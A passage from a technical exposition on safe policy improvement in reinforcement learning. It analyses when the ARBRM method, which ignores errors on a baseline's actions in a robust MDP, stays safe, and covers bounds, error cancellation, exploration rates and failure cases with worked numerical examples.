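The simplification removes the benefit of randomising. A robust MDP with rectangular errors always has a deterministic solution, so solving ARBRM never requires a randomised policy. In the earlier example, a coin flip guaranteed a gain of 1/2. The baseline's first action $a_1$ leads to the second state with unknown probability, which ARBRM fixes at its estimate $q$. Under this estimate, continuing with $a_1$ and then improving the second choice gains $q$ over the baseline, and switching to $a_2$ gains $1-q$. ARBRM takes the larger of the two and reports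 a gain of at least 1/2, although the guaranteed gain of either policy is actually 0.

### Solving the robust MDP

With the errors on baseline pairs gone, the equation for the value of each state becomes

$$v(x)=\max\Big\{r(x,\pi_B(x))+\gamma\sum_y\hat P(y\mid x,\pi_B(x))\,v(y),\ \max_{a\neq\pi_B(x)}\ \min_{\xi(\cdot\mid x,a)}\Big[r(x,a)+\gamma\sum_y\xi(y\mid x,a)\,v(y)\Big]\Big\}.$$

ARBRM uses the estimated value of the baseline's action and the worst-case value of every alternative. It switches to an alternative in a state only if that alternative's worst-case value is higher.

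Value iteration solves the equation by repeated substitution. It starts with any guess for $v$, such as zero everywhere, computes the right-hand side for every state, and uses the results as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error in the values by at most $\gamma$, so reducing that error to 1% of its initial size takes at most 44 rounds at $\gamma=0.9$ and 459 at $\gamma=0.99$.

The only added computation compared with an ordinary MDP is the inner minimum, which finds the worst allowed transition probabilities for one state-action pair. With an $\ell_1$ error of $e$, at most $e/2$ of the probability can move, since each unit moved counts once where it leaves and once where it arrives. The worst case moves this probability from the next states with the highest values to the one with the lowest.

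Suppose an action leads to three states with estimated probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values 10, 5 and 0. The expected value is 6.5. With $e=0.4$, nature moves 0.2 from the first state to the third, so the probabilities become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and the expected value drops to 4.5. With $e=1.4$, nature moves 0.7 to the third state, taking 0.5 from the first and 0.2 from the second, and the expected value drops to 0.5.

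Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give a neat proof that no other allowed change is worse. Number the next states from the lowest value $v_1$ to the highest $v_n$, and let $F_k$ be the total probability of the first $k$ of them. The expected value is then

$$v_n-\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(v_{k+1}-v_k)\,F_k,$$

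so it falls as any $F_k$ rises. No allowed distribution can raise an $F_k$ by more than $e/2$, or above 1. The shift just described raises every $F_k$ as far as these limits permit, all at the same time. The result depends on the order of the values and not on their sizes, and all state-action pairs use the same values, so the planner needs to sort the states only once per round.

In the small case, nature moves 0.262 of the alternative's probability from success to failure. This lowers its chance of success from 0.8 to 0.538 and its expected result from 8 to 5.38.

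Policy iteration is the other standard method. Unlike value iteration, it reaches the exact solution in finitely many rounds. Each round computes the worst-case value of the current policy in every state, then switches, wherever this helps, to the action with the best worst case given those values. The method stops when no switch helps. To compute the worst-case values, the planner solves a system of linear equations for one candidate worst model, shifts probability again based on the new values, and repeats until the model stops changing.

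The baseline is a convenient starting policy for ARBRM. Its transitions have no error, so computing its value requires no inner loop. Each later policy, evaluated under its own worst model in $\tilde\Xi$, is at least as good as the baseline in every state.

Linear programming solves ordinary MDPs directly but is harder to apply here. Grand-Clément derives a linear program for rectangular robust MDPs, but it needs a block of variables for every deterministic policy, and the number of such policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Zhong and Ye avoid this by encoding a whole run of policy iteration in one linear program. For a fixed discount factor, its size is polynomial, and its solutions include every optimal policy.

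### How long the computation takes

Proposition 7 also claims that the robust MDP can be solved in polynomial time. Its proof cites a 2013 result by Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick on games in which two players take turns. That result does not establish the claim, because the known translation from a robust MDP to such a game gives nature one action for each corner of the uncertainty set, and the number of corners can be exponential in the number of states. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_{\infty}$ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to a similar claim about sets that limit the error of each next-state probability separately. The objection also applies here because the $\ell_1$ sets can have exponentially many corners too.

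The claim itself is correct for a fixed discount factor. Suilen and Pérez later proved it, showing in April 2026 that policy iteration runs in polynomial time for all rectangular sets described by linear inequalities, which include $\ell_1$ sets. If the discount factor is part of the input, a polynomial-time algorithm for this general class would also solve parity games, a kind of two-player game on a graph, in polynomial time. Researchers have long sought such an algorithm for parity games.

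A month later, Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*, proved the first strongly polynomial bound for $\ell_1$ sets, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities have. They also ran policy iteration in exact arithmetic on problems with up to 256 states. On four standard benchmarks, including grid navigation and inventory management, the number of rounds stayed in the low double digits. On a fifth problem, which they built to be slow, it grew in proportion to the number of states. All the counts were several orders of magnitude below the theoretical limit.

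In October 2026 Zhong and Ye lowered the limit to the order of

$$\big(|X|(|A|-1)+1\big)\big(|X|^4+|X|^2|A|\big)$$

operations. With a fixed number of actions per state, this grows with the fifth power of the number of states, where the bound from May grew faster than the seventh. The expression hides a factor that depends on $\gamma$. It is at most about the square of the number of steps after which $\gamma^k$ falls below $(1-\gamma)/2$, which is 29 steps at $\gamma=0.9$ and 528 at $\gamma=0.99$. Far-sighted problems can therefore cost much more, though the benchmarks suggest that typical ones stay well under the limit.

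### Accepting a policy that the exact objective rejects

In the small case, ARBRM compares the alternative's worst result of 5.38 with the baseline's estimated result of 5.00. It switches to the alternative and reports a guaranteed gain of 0.38.

The exact objective keeps the error of 0.120 on the baseline's action. The two actions form different state-action pairs, so the same model can have the worst case for the alternative and the best case for the baseline. In that model, the baseline's chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.56, and the alternative is worth 5.38 while the baseline is worth 5.60. Switching therefore has a guaranteed gain of $-0.22$. Switching with probability $p$ scales this to $-0.22p$, so the best choice is to keep the baseline.

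More exploration removes the disagreement. If the success rates stay the same but the data has 80 trials of the alternative and 920 of the baseline's action, the errors are 0.414 and 0.122 respectively. The alternative's worst result is 5.93 and the baseline's best is 5.61, so the exact objective also switches to the alternative. With the total fixed at 1,000 records, ARBRM switches once there are at least 39 trials of the alternative, and the exact objective once there are at least 60. From 39 to 59 trials, ARBRM accepts a policy that the exact objective rejects.

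Every model in $\tilde\Xi$ is also in $\Xi$, so a policy's worst gain over $\tilde\Xi$ is at least as large as its worst gain over $\Xi$. ARBRM can therefore overestimate a policy's guaranteed gain but never underestimate it.

The safety proof for the exact objective fails for ARBRM because the proof requires the true model to lie in the uncertainty set. A model in $\tilde\Xi$ must exactly match the observed frequencies on baseline pairs, so the true model is almost always outside the set, even if only slightly. For example, even if the baseline's true chance of success is 0.5, the probability of exactly 475 successes in 950 attempts is only about 2.6%.

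ARBRM's decision is therefore unproven in this case, though very probably right. If the trials were random, the observed success rates of 0.8 and 0.5 are about five standard errors apart, a gap that chance alone would hardly ever produce. The exact objective rules out the switch largely because the $\ell_1$ bound is loose.

### Two methods that keep every error

Petrik and colleagues compare ARBRM with two methods that do not change the error function. Their Algorithm 2 solves the robust MDP with the full errors and then applies the standard test from the previous section. That test uses the baseline's best case, which is computed by the same inner step in the opposite direction, moving probability to the highest-value state.

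The test is essential because, without it, a robust MDP with full errors would switch even more readily than ARBRM. This MDP evaluates the baseline's action by its worst case as well, so in the small case it compares 5.38 with 4.40.

Algorithm 3, the reward-adjusted MDP or RaMDP, replaces the inner minimisation with a penalty on the reward:

$$\hat r(x,a)=r(x,a)-w\,e(x,a),\qquad\text{with the weight}\quad w=\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

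The planner solves an ordinary MDP with these rewards and the estimated transitions, then compares the penalised return with the baseline's best-case return. The penalty works because every state's value is at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in magnitude, so an error of $e$ changes the expected value of the next state by at most $eR_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. A policy's penalised return therefore never exceeds its worst-case return, which makes RaMDP at least as conservative as Algorithm 2, and usually more so.

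If we take 10 as the largest possible value in the small case and ignore discounting, the penalty on the alternative is $10\times0.524=5.24$, which lowers its result from 8 to 2.76. The true worst case lowers it by only half as much, because failure is worth 0, whereas the penalty allows for states worth $-10$.

The table shows how the rules apply to the small case. The second-to-last column gives the number of trials, out of 1,000 records, that each rule needs before it switches.

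| Rule | Value of the alternative at 50 trials | Value it has to beat | Trials needed | Safety theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust MDP without a test | 5.38 | 4.40 (baseline's worst case) | 27 | No |
| ARBRM | 5.38 | 5.00 (baseline's estimate) | 39 | No |
| Exact objective | 5.38 | 5.60 (baseline's best case) | 60 | Yes |
| Algorithm 2 | 5.38 | 5.60 (baseline's best case) | 60 | Yes |
| RaMDP | 2.76 | 5.60 (baseline's best case) | 255 | Yes |

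Petrik and colleagues prove that Algorithm 2 and RaMDP are safe whenever the error function holds, and that RaMDP has the same loss bound as Algorithm 2. They give no such proof for ARBRM, although it did well in their experiments.

Algorithm 2 matches the exact objective in the table only because the two actions share no pair. In larger problems it accepts or rejects a whole policy at once, while ARBRM can depart from the baseline in one state and keep it in another.

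A planner who wants both ARBRM's flexibility and a proof of safety can run ARBRM, restore all the errors, and then apply the standard test to the resulting policy. A policy that passes is safe, but in the example with $+10$ and $-10$, the test rejects the optimal policy that ARBRM finds.

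## When ignoring the error on baseline actions is justified

ARBRM has no safety theorem, so the case for it depends on whether the errors it ignores would have changed the decision. Petrik and colleagues give two reasons to expect that they would not. First, the baseline generates most of the records in practice, so the estimates for baseline state-action pairs should be close to the truth. Second, an error in the transition probabilities often affects the returns of the baseline and the new policy alike, so it has little effect on the difference between them. Either reason can hold without the other, and they cover different state-action pairs.

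### Plentiful data

Suppose the records contain $N$ visits to a state, and trials make up a share $\varepsilon$ of them, spread evenly over the $|A|-1$ alternatives. The baseline pair then has $(1-\varepsilon)N$ records and each alternative has $\varepsilon N/(|A|-1)$. The error function is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so the error of an alternative is larger than the error of the baseline pair by the factor

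$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(|A|-1)}{\varepsilon}}.$$

With four actions, the factor is 7.5 at an exploration rate of 5% and 17 at a rate of 1%. It doesn't depend on the number of visits, the number of states or $\delta$. Under a uniformly random behaviour policy, like the one used in the grid experiment of Petrik and colleagues, the exploration rate $\varepsilon$ is 75% and the factor is 1. In that case, having plenty of data doesn't justify treating baseline pairs differently from the rest.

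A large factor means only that the planner estimates the baseline pair more accurately than the alternatives. ARBRM assumes that the baseline pair's error is zero, and how close the error comes to zero depends on the number of visits. The table uses ten states, four actions, $\delta=0.05$ and an exploration rate of 5%. It lists 2, the maximum, wherever the formula gives a larger value.

| Visits to the state | Records of the baseline pair | Error of the baseline pair | Records of each alternative | Error of each alternative |
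|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 0.05 | 167 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 0.17 | 17 | 1.28 |
| 100 | 95 | 0.54 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 20 | 19 | 1.20 | 0.3 | 2 |

At 10,000 visits, the estimate for the baseline pair puts at most 2.7% of the probability on the wrong next states. At 20 visits, the bound is 60%. Whether data is plentiful therefore depends on the number of visits to each state, and a log with millions of records can still have states with too few.

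States with few records are often the ones that a new policy would visit. At an exploration rate of 5%, the data include each of the three alternatives on about 1.7% of visits. If the process reaches some state only after two particular alternatives in a row, that state gets about three records for every 10,000 visits to the state where the sequence begins. A new policy that chooses both alternatives may spend much of its time there. If it then takes the baseline action, ARBRM treats the outcome as known.

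### How far the new policy can fall below the baseline

Lemma 10 of the 2016 paper can be used to quantify this risk by comparing one policy's returns under two models with the same rewards. If the transition probabilities under the policy differ by at most $e(x)$ in state $x$, the two returns differ by at most $\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average of $e(x)$ over the policy's visits. The bound holds with visits counted under either model.

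Petrik and colleagues do not apply the lemma to ARBRM, but a bound follows in a few steps. Let $P^\circ$ be a hybrid model that equals the estimate $\hat P$ on baseline pairs and the truth $P^\star$ on all others. If the error function holds, $P^\circ$ lies in the smaller set $\tilde\Xi$ that ARBRM uses. The shortfall of ARBRM's policy $\tilde\pi_S$ splits into three differences:

$$\begin{aligned}\rho(\pi_B,P^\star)-\rho(\tilde\pi_S,P^\star)={}&\big[\rho(\pi_B,P^\star)-\rho(\pi_B,P^\circ)\big]\\&+\big[\rho(\pi_B,P^\circ)-\rho(\tilde\pi_S,P^\circ)\big]\\&+\big[\rho(\tilde\pi_S,P^\circ)-\rho(\tilde\pi_S,P^\star)\big].\end{aligned}$$

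The middle line is at most zero, because $\tilde\pi_S$ does at least as well as the baseline under every model in $\tilde\Xi$. The lemma bounds the other two. The models $P^\circ$ and $P^\star$ differ only on baseline pairs, so the last line involves only those visits on which $\tilde\pi_S$ still follows the baseline. Writing $e_B(x)$ for $e(x,\pi_B(x))$, this gives

$$\rho(\pi_B,P^\star)-\rho(\tilde\pi_S,P^\star)\ \le\ \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\sum_x u_{\pi_B}(x)\,e_B(x)+\sum_{x:\ \tilde\pi_S(x)=\pi_B(x)}u_{\tilde\pi_S}(x)\,e_B(x)\Big),$$

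with both occupancies taken under the true model.

If the baseline pairs have no error, the bound is zero and the policy is safe, which agrees with Proposition 7. The bound lacks the factor of 2 in Theorem 5 because that theorem compares the truth with any model in the set, which may be $2e$ away, whereas here the comparison is with the estimate at the centre. If ARBRM reports a positive gain, the middle line is at most minus that gain, so the planner can subtract the gain from the bound. A reported gain larger than the bound would prove the policy safe.

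In practice the bound is rarely that small. With $\gamma=0.9$, $R_{\max}=1$ and 10,000 visits to every state, every baseline error is 0.0535. The factor in front is 90, so the baseline's sum contributes 4.8 and the new policy's sum contributes up to another 4.8. The total can therefore reach 9.6, when returns range from $-10$ to $10$. Ample data alone doesn't prove safety, since bringing the total below 1 would take about 880,000 records of every baseline pair.

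Part of the slack comes from the lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual argument lets two models drift apart by the same amount at every step, even after the drift exceeds the whole probability. They track how much the two distributions still overlap and obtain the best possible bound for a single policy with the same error everywhere. Rescaled to rewards between $-1$ and $1$, it is

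$$2\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e/2)}\Big),$$

or 3.9 instead of 4.8. Two models attain it. Under one, the process stays in a good state for ever and earns 10; under the other, it has a 2.7% chance at each step of dropping into a bad state for good, and earns 6.1. For the two policies together the bound falls from 9.6 to 7.8, which is still most of half the scale.

The two sums behave very differently when visits are uneven. In the baseline's sum, states with large errors carry little weight, because the baseline seldom visits them. If the log contains $n_B$ baseline records, distributed over the states according to the baseline's occupancy, then

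$$\sum_x u_{\pi_B}(x)\,e_B(x)\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2|X|}{n_B}\log\frac{|X||A|2^{|X|}}{\delta}}.$$

With 95,000 baseline records and ten states, the right-hand side is 0.0535 however unevenly the visits fall.

No such limit applies to the new policy's sum. Suppose one state has only 20 of 100,000 records. It adds $0.0002\times1.20=0.00024$ to the baseline's sum. If the new policy makes a tenth of its visits there and takes the baseline's action, the state adds 0.12 to the new policy's sum, which adds 10.8 to the bound. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a general result of the same form, in which the error in evaluating a policy has one term for the model's error on the data and another for the gap between that policy and the one that collected the data.

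### Errors that cancel

The bound can be loose because it treats the errors in the two returns as unrelated and ignores that they can cancel. If ARBRM outputs the baseline itself, the true shortfall is zero, but the bound is still 9.6.

The proof of Lemma 10 contains an exact formula that shows when errors cancel. Let $\Delta(y\mid x)$ be the true probability of next state $y$ minus the estimated one at the baseline pair of $x$, and let $G(\xi)=\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)$ be the gain of a deterministic policy $\pi$ under a model. Then

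$$G(P^\star)-G(P^\circ)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_x\sum_y\Delta(y\mid x)\,\big[s(x)\,u_\pi(x)\,v_\pi(y)-u_{\pi_B}(x)\,v_{\pi_B}(y)\big].$$

Here $s(x)$ is 1 where $\pi$ takes the baseline's action and 0 elsewhere. The occupancies are computed under the true model, and $v_\pi(y)$ is the value of following $\pi$ from $y$ under $P^\circ$.

When both policies take the same action in a state, the bracket is a difference between two nearly identical products. The errors $\Delta(y\mid x)$ sum to zero over the next states, so adding a constant to all the values has no effect. The state therefore contributes nothing if both policies reach it equally often and $v_\pi(y)-v_{\pi_B}(y)$ is the same for every possible next state $y$. The two-state example with $+10$ and $-10$ meets both conditions.

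When the conditions hold only roughly, most of the error still cancels. If a state's occupancy is 0.10 under the baseline and 0.12 under the new policy, and both policies act the same from there on, the error enters the comparison with a weight of 0.02. The shortfall bound adds the occupancies instead of subtracting them, so its weight on the error is 0.22.

Where the new policy departs from the baseline, $s(x)$ is 0 and nothing offsets the baseline's term. ARBRM still sets the error on the baseline action to zero there, which only plentiful data can justify. In the earlier example, the company switches actions in one of its ten customer states, and the errors in the other nine cancel exactly. In the state where it switches, ARBRM compares the alternative's worst-case chance of a sale, 0.767, with the baseline's estimated chance, 0.6. The resulting average gain over the ten states is 0.017,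 twice the 0.008 that the exact objective guarantees.

Cancellation can still greatly reduce the risk. Suppose the errors cancel in every shared state, and the new policy differs from the baseline in states that make up a tenth of the baseline's visits. With errors of 0.0535, the largest possible shortfall is then $90\times0.1\times0.0535\approx0.5$ instead of 9.6.

The battery problem of Petrik and colleagues shows that one of the two conditions can hold without the other. An operator buys and sells energy at random prices, and knows the physics of the battery but not the probabilities of price changes. Those probabilities don't depend on what the operator does, so prices occur with the same frequencies under every policy. But two policies may leave different amounts of charge in the battery when the price rises, and a full battery gains more value from the rise than an empty one. An error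 in the price model therefore cancels only partly when the policies are compared.

Researchers who compare designs by simulation use the same idea. Song's *Input-output uncertainty comparisons for optimization via simulation* calls the joint effect of shared estimation errors on several systems the common-input-data effect, and uses it to build confidence intervals for the differences between them. *Input-Output Uncertainty Comparisons for DOvS*, by Song and Nelson, proves that a procedure of this kind gives the intended statistical guarantee as data and simulation effort grow. *Introductory Tutorial*, by He and Song, explains that comparing is usually easier than estimating because the planner only has to rank the options correctly.

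Their example also shows how a shared error can reverse the order of the options. A firm earns a price for each customer served, pays for waiting time, and chooses how many customers to admit to a queue, between 5 and 11. All seven options depend on the same two estimates, the arrival rate and the mean service time. At the true values of 1.1 and 1.4, a capacity of 6 is best, but when service is fast and arrivals are few, 11 beats 5. An error in the service time doesn't cancel, because slow service costs more when the queue is long.

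Statistical work on recorded data also supports the cancellation argument. *Δ-OPE* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) shows that one can often estimate the difference in value between a learnt policy and the production policy with much less variance than either value alone, provided the two values covary positively. In *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (2022), the variance of the estimated difference drops to zero when the two policies coincide. These results concern random error in an average case, not the worst model in a set, so they do not guarantee cancellation.

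### Checks on the data

A planner can test both arguments before deployment. The simplest check is to predict from the estimated model how often the new policy will visit each state. Where the new policy keeps the baseline's action, the planner multiplies that frequency by the error for the state and that action. A few large products usually reveal the states where ARBRM relies on little data. Where the new policy departs from the baseline, the planner instead multiplies the same error by the baseline's occupancy of the state.

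The planner can also compute the shortfall bound. Lemma 10 allows it to take the baseline's occupancy from the estimated model. The new policy's occupancy depends on alternatives whose transitions are uncertain, but the planner can find its worst case over $\tilde\Xi$ with an ordinary robust evaluation. It sets the reward to $e_B(x)$ where the policy follows the baseline and to 0 elsewhere, then maximizes the total over $\tilde\Xi$. If ARBRM's reported gain exceeds the resulting bound, the policy is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$.

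A sharper but approximate check accounts for cancellation. For each state, the planner uses the estimated model to compute the bracket in the exact formula, then finds the gap between the bracket's largest and smallest values over the next states. The state can contribute at most half its error times this gap. Adding up these maximum contributions and multiplying by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ gives a margin to compare with the reported gain. The check is not a proof, because the occupancies and values in the bracket also contain errors.

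Gonzalez-Hodar, Milz and Song (2025), in *Nonparametric Robust Comparison of Solutions under Input Uncertainty*, use a similar approximation for simulated systems. For each pair of options, they search one shared set of models for the worst difference in performance, and they make the search easy by replacing each option's performance with a linear approximation. They prove that, as the data grow, the resulting set of candidates contains the best option with the chosen probability, provided the simulation effort grows faster than the data. Their procedure keeps the shared errors, which ARBRM deletes.

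If the checks find only a few states with little data, the planner can restore the errors on the baseline pairs in those states and leave the errors on the other baseline pairs at zero. The baseline's return then varies between models, so Proposition 7 no longer applies exactly, but states that the baseline rarely visits have little effect on its return. For the state with 20 records out of 100,000, the return varies by at most $90\times0.0002\times1.20\approx0.02$. The robust MDP values the baseline's action in that state at its worst case, so a new policy gains nothing if the estimate from 19 records is too high by chance.

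Off-policy evaluation estimates the return of one policy from records of another, which provides a check that does not depend on the model. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it needs data only along the path of the policy it evaluates, so it can be informative even when the records are too poor to find the best policy. The most common estimators weight each record by how much more likely the action is under the new policy than under the behaviour policy. At an exploration rate of 5% with three alternatives, a departure from the baseline gets a weight of 60, and two departures in a row get 3,600. The return estimate for a policy that departs often will therefore have a very wide confidence interval.

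### Choosing the exploration rate

More exploration improves the data on alternatives while barely weakening the data on baseline pairs. In the table, we assume 10,000 visits to each of the company's ten states. For the last column, we also assume that a trial lowers the chance of a sale from 0.6 to 0.4.

| Exploration rate | Error of the baseline pair | Error of each alternative | Sales lost during collection |
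|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.052 | 0.90 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.054 | 0.40 | 1.7% |
| 20% | 0.058 | 0.20 | 6.7% |
| 75% | 0.104 | 0.104 | 25% |

Raising the share of exploratory actions from 5% to 20% halves the error on the alternatives and increases the error on the baseline by only 9%. Lost sales limit exploration more than this added error does.

The amount of exploration needed depends on the smallest improvement worth finding. If an alternative raises the chance of a sale by $g$ and the estimates are accurate, ARBRM switches once half the alternative's error is below $g$, which takes about $13.6/(2g^2)$ trials. An improvement of 0.25 needs 109 trials and an improvement of 0.1 needs 681. With three alternatives and 10,000 visits, these correspond to exploration rates of 3.3% and 20%. A lower rate doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. It spreads the same loss over a longer period, which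 limits the loss at any one time but delays the improvement.

Many companies fix that limit in advance. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) requires the behaviour policy to earn at least a share $\alpha$ of the production policy's reward, whatever the unknown rewards are. For $\alpha=95\%$, a common practice it describes is to give 95% of the traffic to the production policy and choose uniformly among all actions for the rest. With four actions and a deterministic production policy, a quarter of those random choices repeat the production policy's action, so the exploration rate is 3.75%. Exploring at the full $1-\alpha=5\%$ that the limit allows would give each of the other three actions a third more data.

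For a deterministic baseline, Zhu and Kveton's optimal design splits this 5% evenly among the alternatives. For a randomised one, uniform mixing can be wasteful. If the production policy chooses three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and $\alpha$ is 80%, the best uniform mixture gives the least likely action a probability of 0.205. Their method first scales every probability to 80% of its original value and then gives the remainder to the least likely actions, which raises the lowest probability to 0.26. Their setting has no transitions between states. In an MDP, a trial can also lead to worse states later, so the total loss may exceed the immediate loss.

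An even split makes sense only when nobody knows which alternatives are promising. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) prove that uniform randomisation is the best protection against the worst case when the planner knows neither the rewards nor the policy to be evaluated. But even rough knowledge of the rewards can make a targeted split better. In their simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, the policy under evaluation used the ten best. They could evaluate it as accurately with 1,000 records from a behaviour policy that tried only the ten actions with the highest noisy reward estimates as with 100,000 records from uniform randomisation.

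The company has only three alternatives per state, so it has less to gain from such targeting. If it uses all of a state's trials on one promising alternative, that alternative gets 500 records instead of 167, and its error falls from 0.40 to 0.23. The other two alternatives remain unknown, and ARBRM will not choose them.

The rate can also change over time. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) proposes an algorithm that acts cautiously while data is scarce and gradually turns towards less-visited state-action pairs as records accumulate. Its goal is to learn the best policy for the true environment, with no baseline to protect. A similar schedule for ARBRM would start with a low rate, because early records of the baseline pairs show which states are common. It would then direct more trials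 to the states where an improvement would matter most.

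## Where the approximation fails

ARBRM works best when the baseline takes one fixed action in each state, the new policy stays in states with many records, every action has its own transition probabilities, and the system still behaves as it did during data collection. Many real problems break at least one of these conditions. ARBRM may then usually return a policy worse than the baseline, but when several actions share one source of error, the main effect is that it misses improvements.

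### Baselines that randomise

Petrik and colleagues define ARBRM for a deterministic baseline. Extending Proposition 7 to a randomised baseline requires setting the error to zero on every state-action pair that the baseline uses with positive probability, because any of those pairs can affect its return. If the baseline gives every action some probability, every error becomes zero. The uncertainty set then contains only the estimated model, so ARBRM is the same as nominal planning.

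Laroche and colleagues raise this objection. They left ARBRM out of their experiments because their baselines gave positive probability to every action in every state and their comparison already included nominal planning. They also argued that ARBRM's complexity makes its safety hard to check by experiment except on simple tasks, and that the safety test that would restore a guarantee failed consistently in their experiments. The complexity matters less than they suggest, since ARBRM only requires solving a robust MDP.

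The effect of randomisation depends on how one describes the baseline. The company from the earlier sections has 9,800 records of its usual actions and about six or seven of each alternative. If it describes its baseline as the usual action and treats the other 2% of steps as trials, the alternatives still have errors of about 2 and ARBRM changes nothing. If it instead describes the baseline as a randomised policy that takes the usual action 98% of the time, all forty errors are zero with the same data. ARBRM then makes the same mistakes as nominal planning and switches to an inferior alternative in about 45% of the states.

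A natural response is to separate the baseline's deterministic core from the exploration around it. This is easy when the organisation has a written rule and its software adds and marks the exploratory trials. Written rules are often deterministic for good reason. For example, Grand-Clément points out that randomised treatment choices may be hard to explain to practitioners.

Separating a deterministic core from experiments is much harder when the records come from many people using their own judgement. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* notes that one can estimate an unknown baseline from the data, but the estimate gives only the frequency of each action, not which choices were experiments. Suppose that in some state doctors choose drug A, worth 0, for 55% of patients and drug B, worth 1, for the rest. Current practice then has an average value of 0.45.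 The rule "always A" looks like a deterministic core, but no hospital follows it and its value is 0, so a policy can be safe compared with that rule and still be worse than current practice. Separating out a core therefore protects the organisation only if the core performs at least as well as the full mixture.

When there is no such core, a planner can charge each error in proportion to how far the new policy changes the action probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* describes a constraint of this kind from the Soft-SPIBB algorithms, which limits the sum

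$$\sum_a e(x,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid x)-\pi_B(a\mid x)\big|$$

in every state. If both drugs have an error of 0.4, raising B's share from 45% to 55% costs $0.1\times0.8=0.08$, and giving B to everyone costs 0.44. Keeping the baseline costs nothing, and no error has to be set to zero. The constraint is not enough to guarantee safety, though. The original safety proof relied on an assumption about how errors change from one step to the next, and the assumption fails when one action leads to many states.

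### A state with four records

Suppose that in the first state, the baseline stops and receives a reward of 1. An alternative move is known from domain knowledge to lead to a second state, so the model has no error for that move. The data contain four visits to the second state, all from trials of the move. The baseline's action there gives a reward of $+10$ with a true probability of 0.4 and $-10$ otherwise, so its expected value is $-2$, ignoring discounting. ARBRM uses the observed success rate as if it were exact.

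| Successes in four records | Probability | Estimated value | ARBRM's choice | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | −10 | Stop | 1 |
| 1 | 35% | −5 | Stop | 1 |
| 2 | 35% | 0 | Stop | 1 |
| 3 | 15% | 5 | Move | −2 |
| 4 | 3% | 10 | Move | −2 |

In 18% of datasets, ARBRM moves to the second state and reports a gain of 4 or 9, while the true return falls by 3. Neither argument for ignoring the error applies here, because four records are too few and the error can't cancel when the baseline never visits the second state. The shortfall bound includes this risk because it covers errors along the new policy's path.

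A few more records do not help much. ARBRM still moves in 17% of datasets with ten records of the second state, and in 6% with twenty. The danger also grows with the number of such states. If ten of them can each be reached by a known move and have four records each, at least one looks better than the baseline in 86% of datasets.

Restoring the error on the baseline's action in the second state, as the previous section suggested for states with little data, solves the problem here. With four records, the error is at its maximum of 2, so the worst case is $-10$ and the planner stops. The restored error must be included in every round of value iteration so that the second state's low value also lowers the value of moving there. However, the planner then misses some real improvements. If the true and recorded success rates were both 0.8, moving would be worth 6, but the planner would need about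 70 records before it moved.

ARBRM partly protects against this failure, because leaving the baseline's path requires an alternative action and ARBRM keeps the errors on alternatives. If the planner had to estimate the move from data, it would also have only four records of the move, since every visit to the second state came from that move. The move's error would be 2, ARBRM would value the move as if it led straight to the loss of 10, and the planner would stop.

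Domain knowledge removes this protection by making the first step certain while the later steps stay uncertain. The battery operator, who knows the physics but not the prices, is in this position.

### One action that leads to many states

The protection is also weaker when an action has many possible next states, because the action can then have far more records than any state it leads to. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* shows this with a state that has a single action, which leads to one of $n$ final states with equal probability. If the first state has $N$ records and final state $i$ has $N_i$, then

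$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_i}}\ \ge\ \sqrt n\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt N}.$$

The errors in the final states are therefore on average at least $\sqrt n$ times as large as the error in the first state. With 400 records and 100 final states, they are at least ten times as large.

The paper uses this example against the safety proof for Soft-SPIBB. The proof assumed that the expected error at the next step is at most $\kappa$ times the current error, for some $\kappa$ below $1/\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.95$, $\kappa$ would have to be below 1.053, but even two final states require a $\kappa$ of at least 1.41. The paper also tested randomly generated MDPs and found no baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption for any discount factor above 0.6.

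Under this construction, the error ARBRM keeps for an alternative may be much smaller than the errors it deletes in the states the alternative leads to. Whether this does harm depends on what the new policy does in those states. Suppose an alternative with 400 trials leads to 100 states with four records each, where the baseline's action always pays $+10$ with a chance of 0.4 and $-10$ otherwise. If the new policy takes the baseline's action everywhere, the chance errors largely average out. The average over all 400 records has a standard error of 0.49, so an estimate above 1 would be six standard errors from the true value of $-2$, and ARBRM would almost never make this mistake.

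*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* uses a similar example to show the drawback of too much caution. An action leads to a "forest" of states with good outcomes, each visited only a few times. A method that penalises every rarely visited state rejects the action, even though the data contain enough evidence that its average outcome is good.

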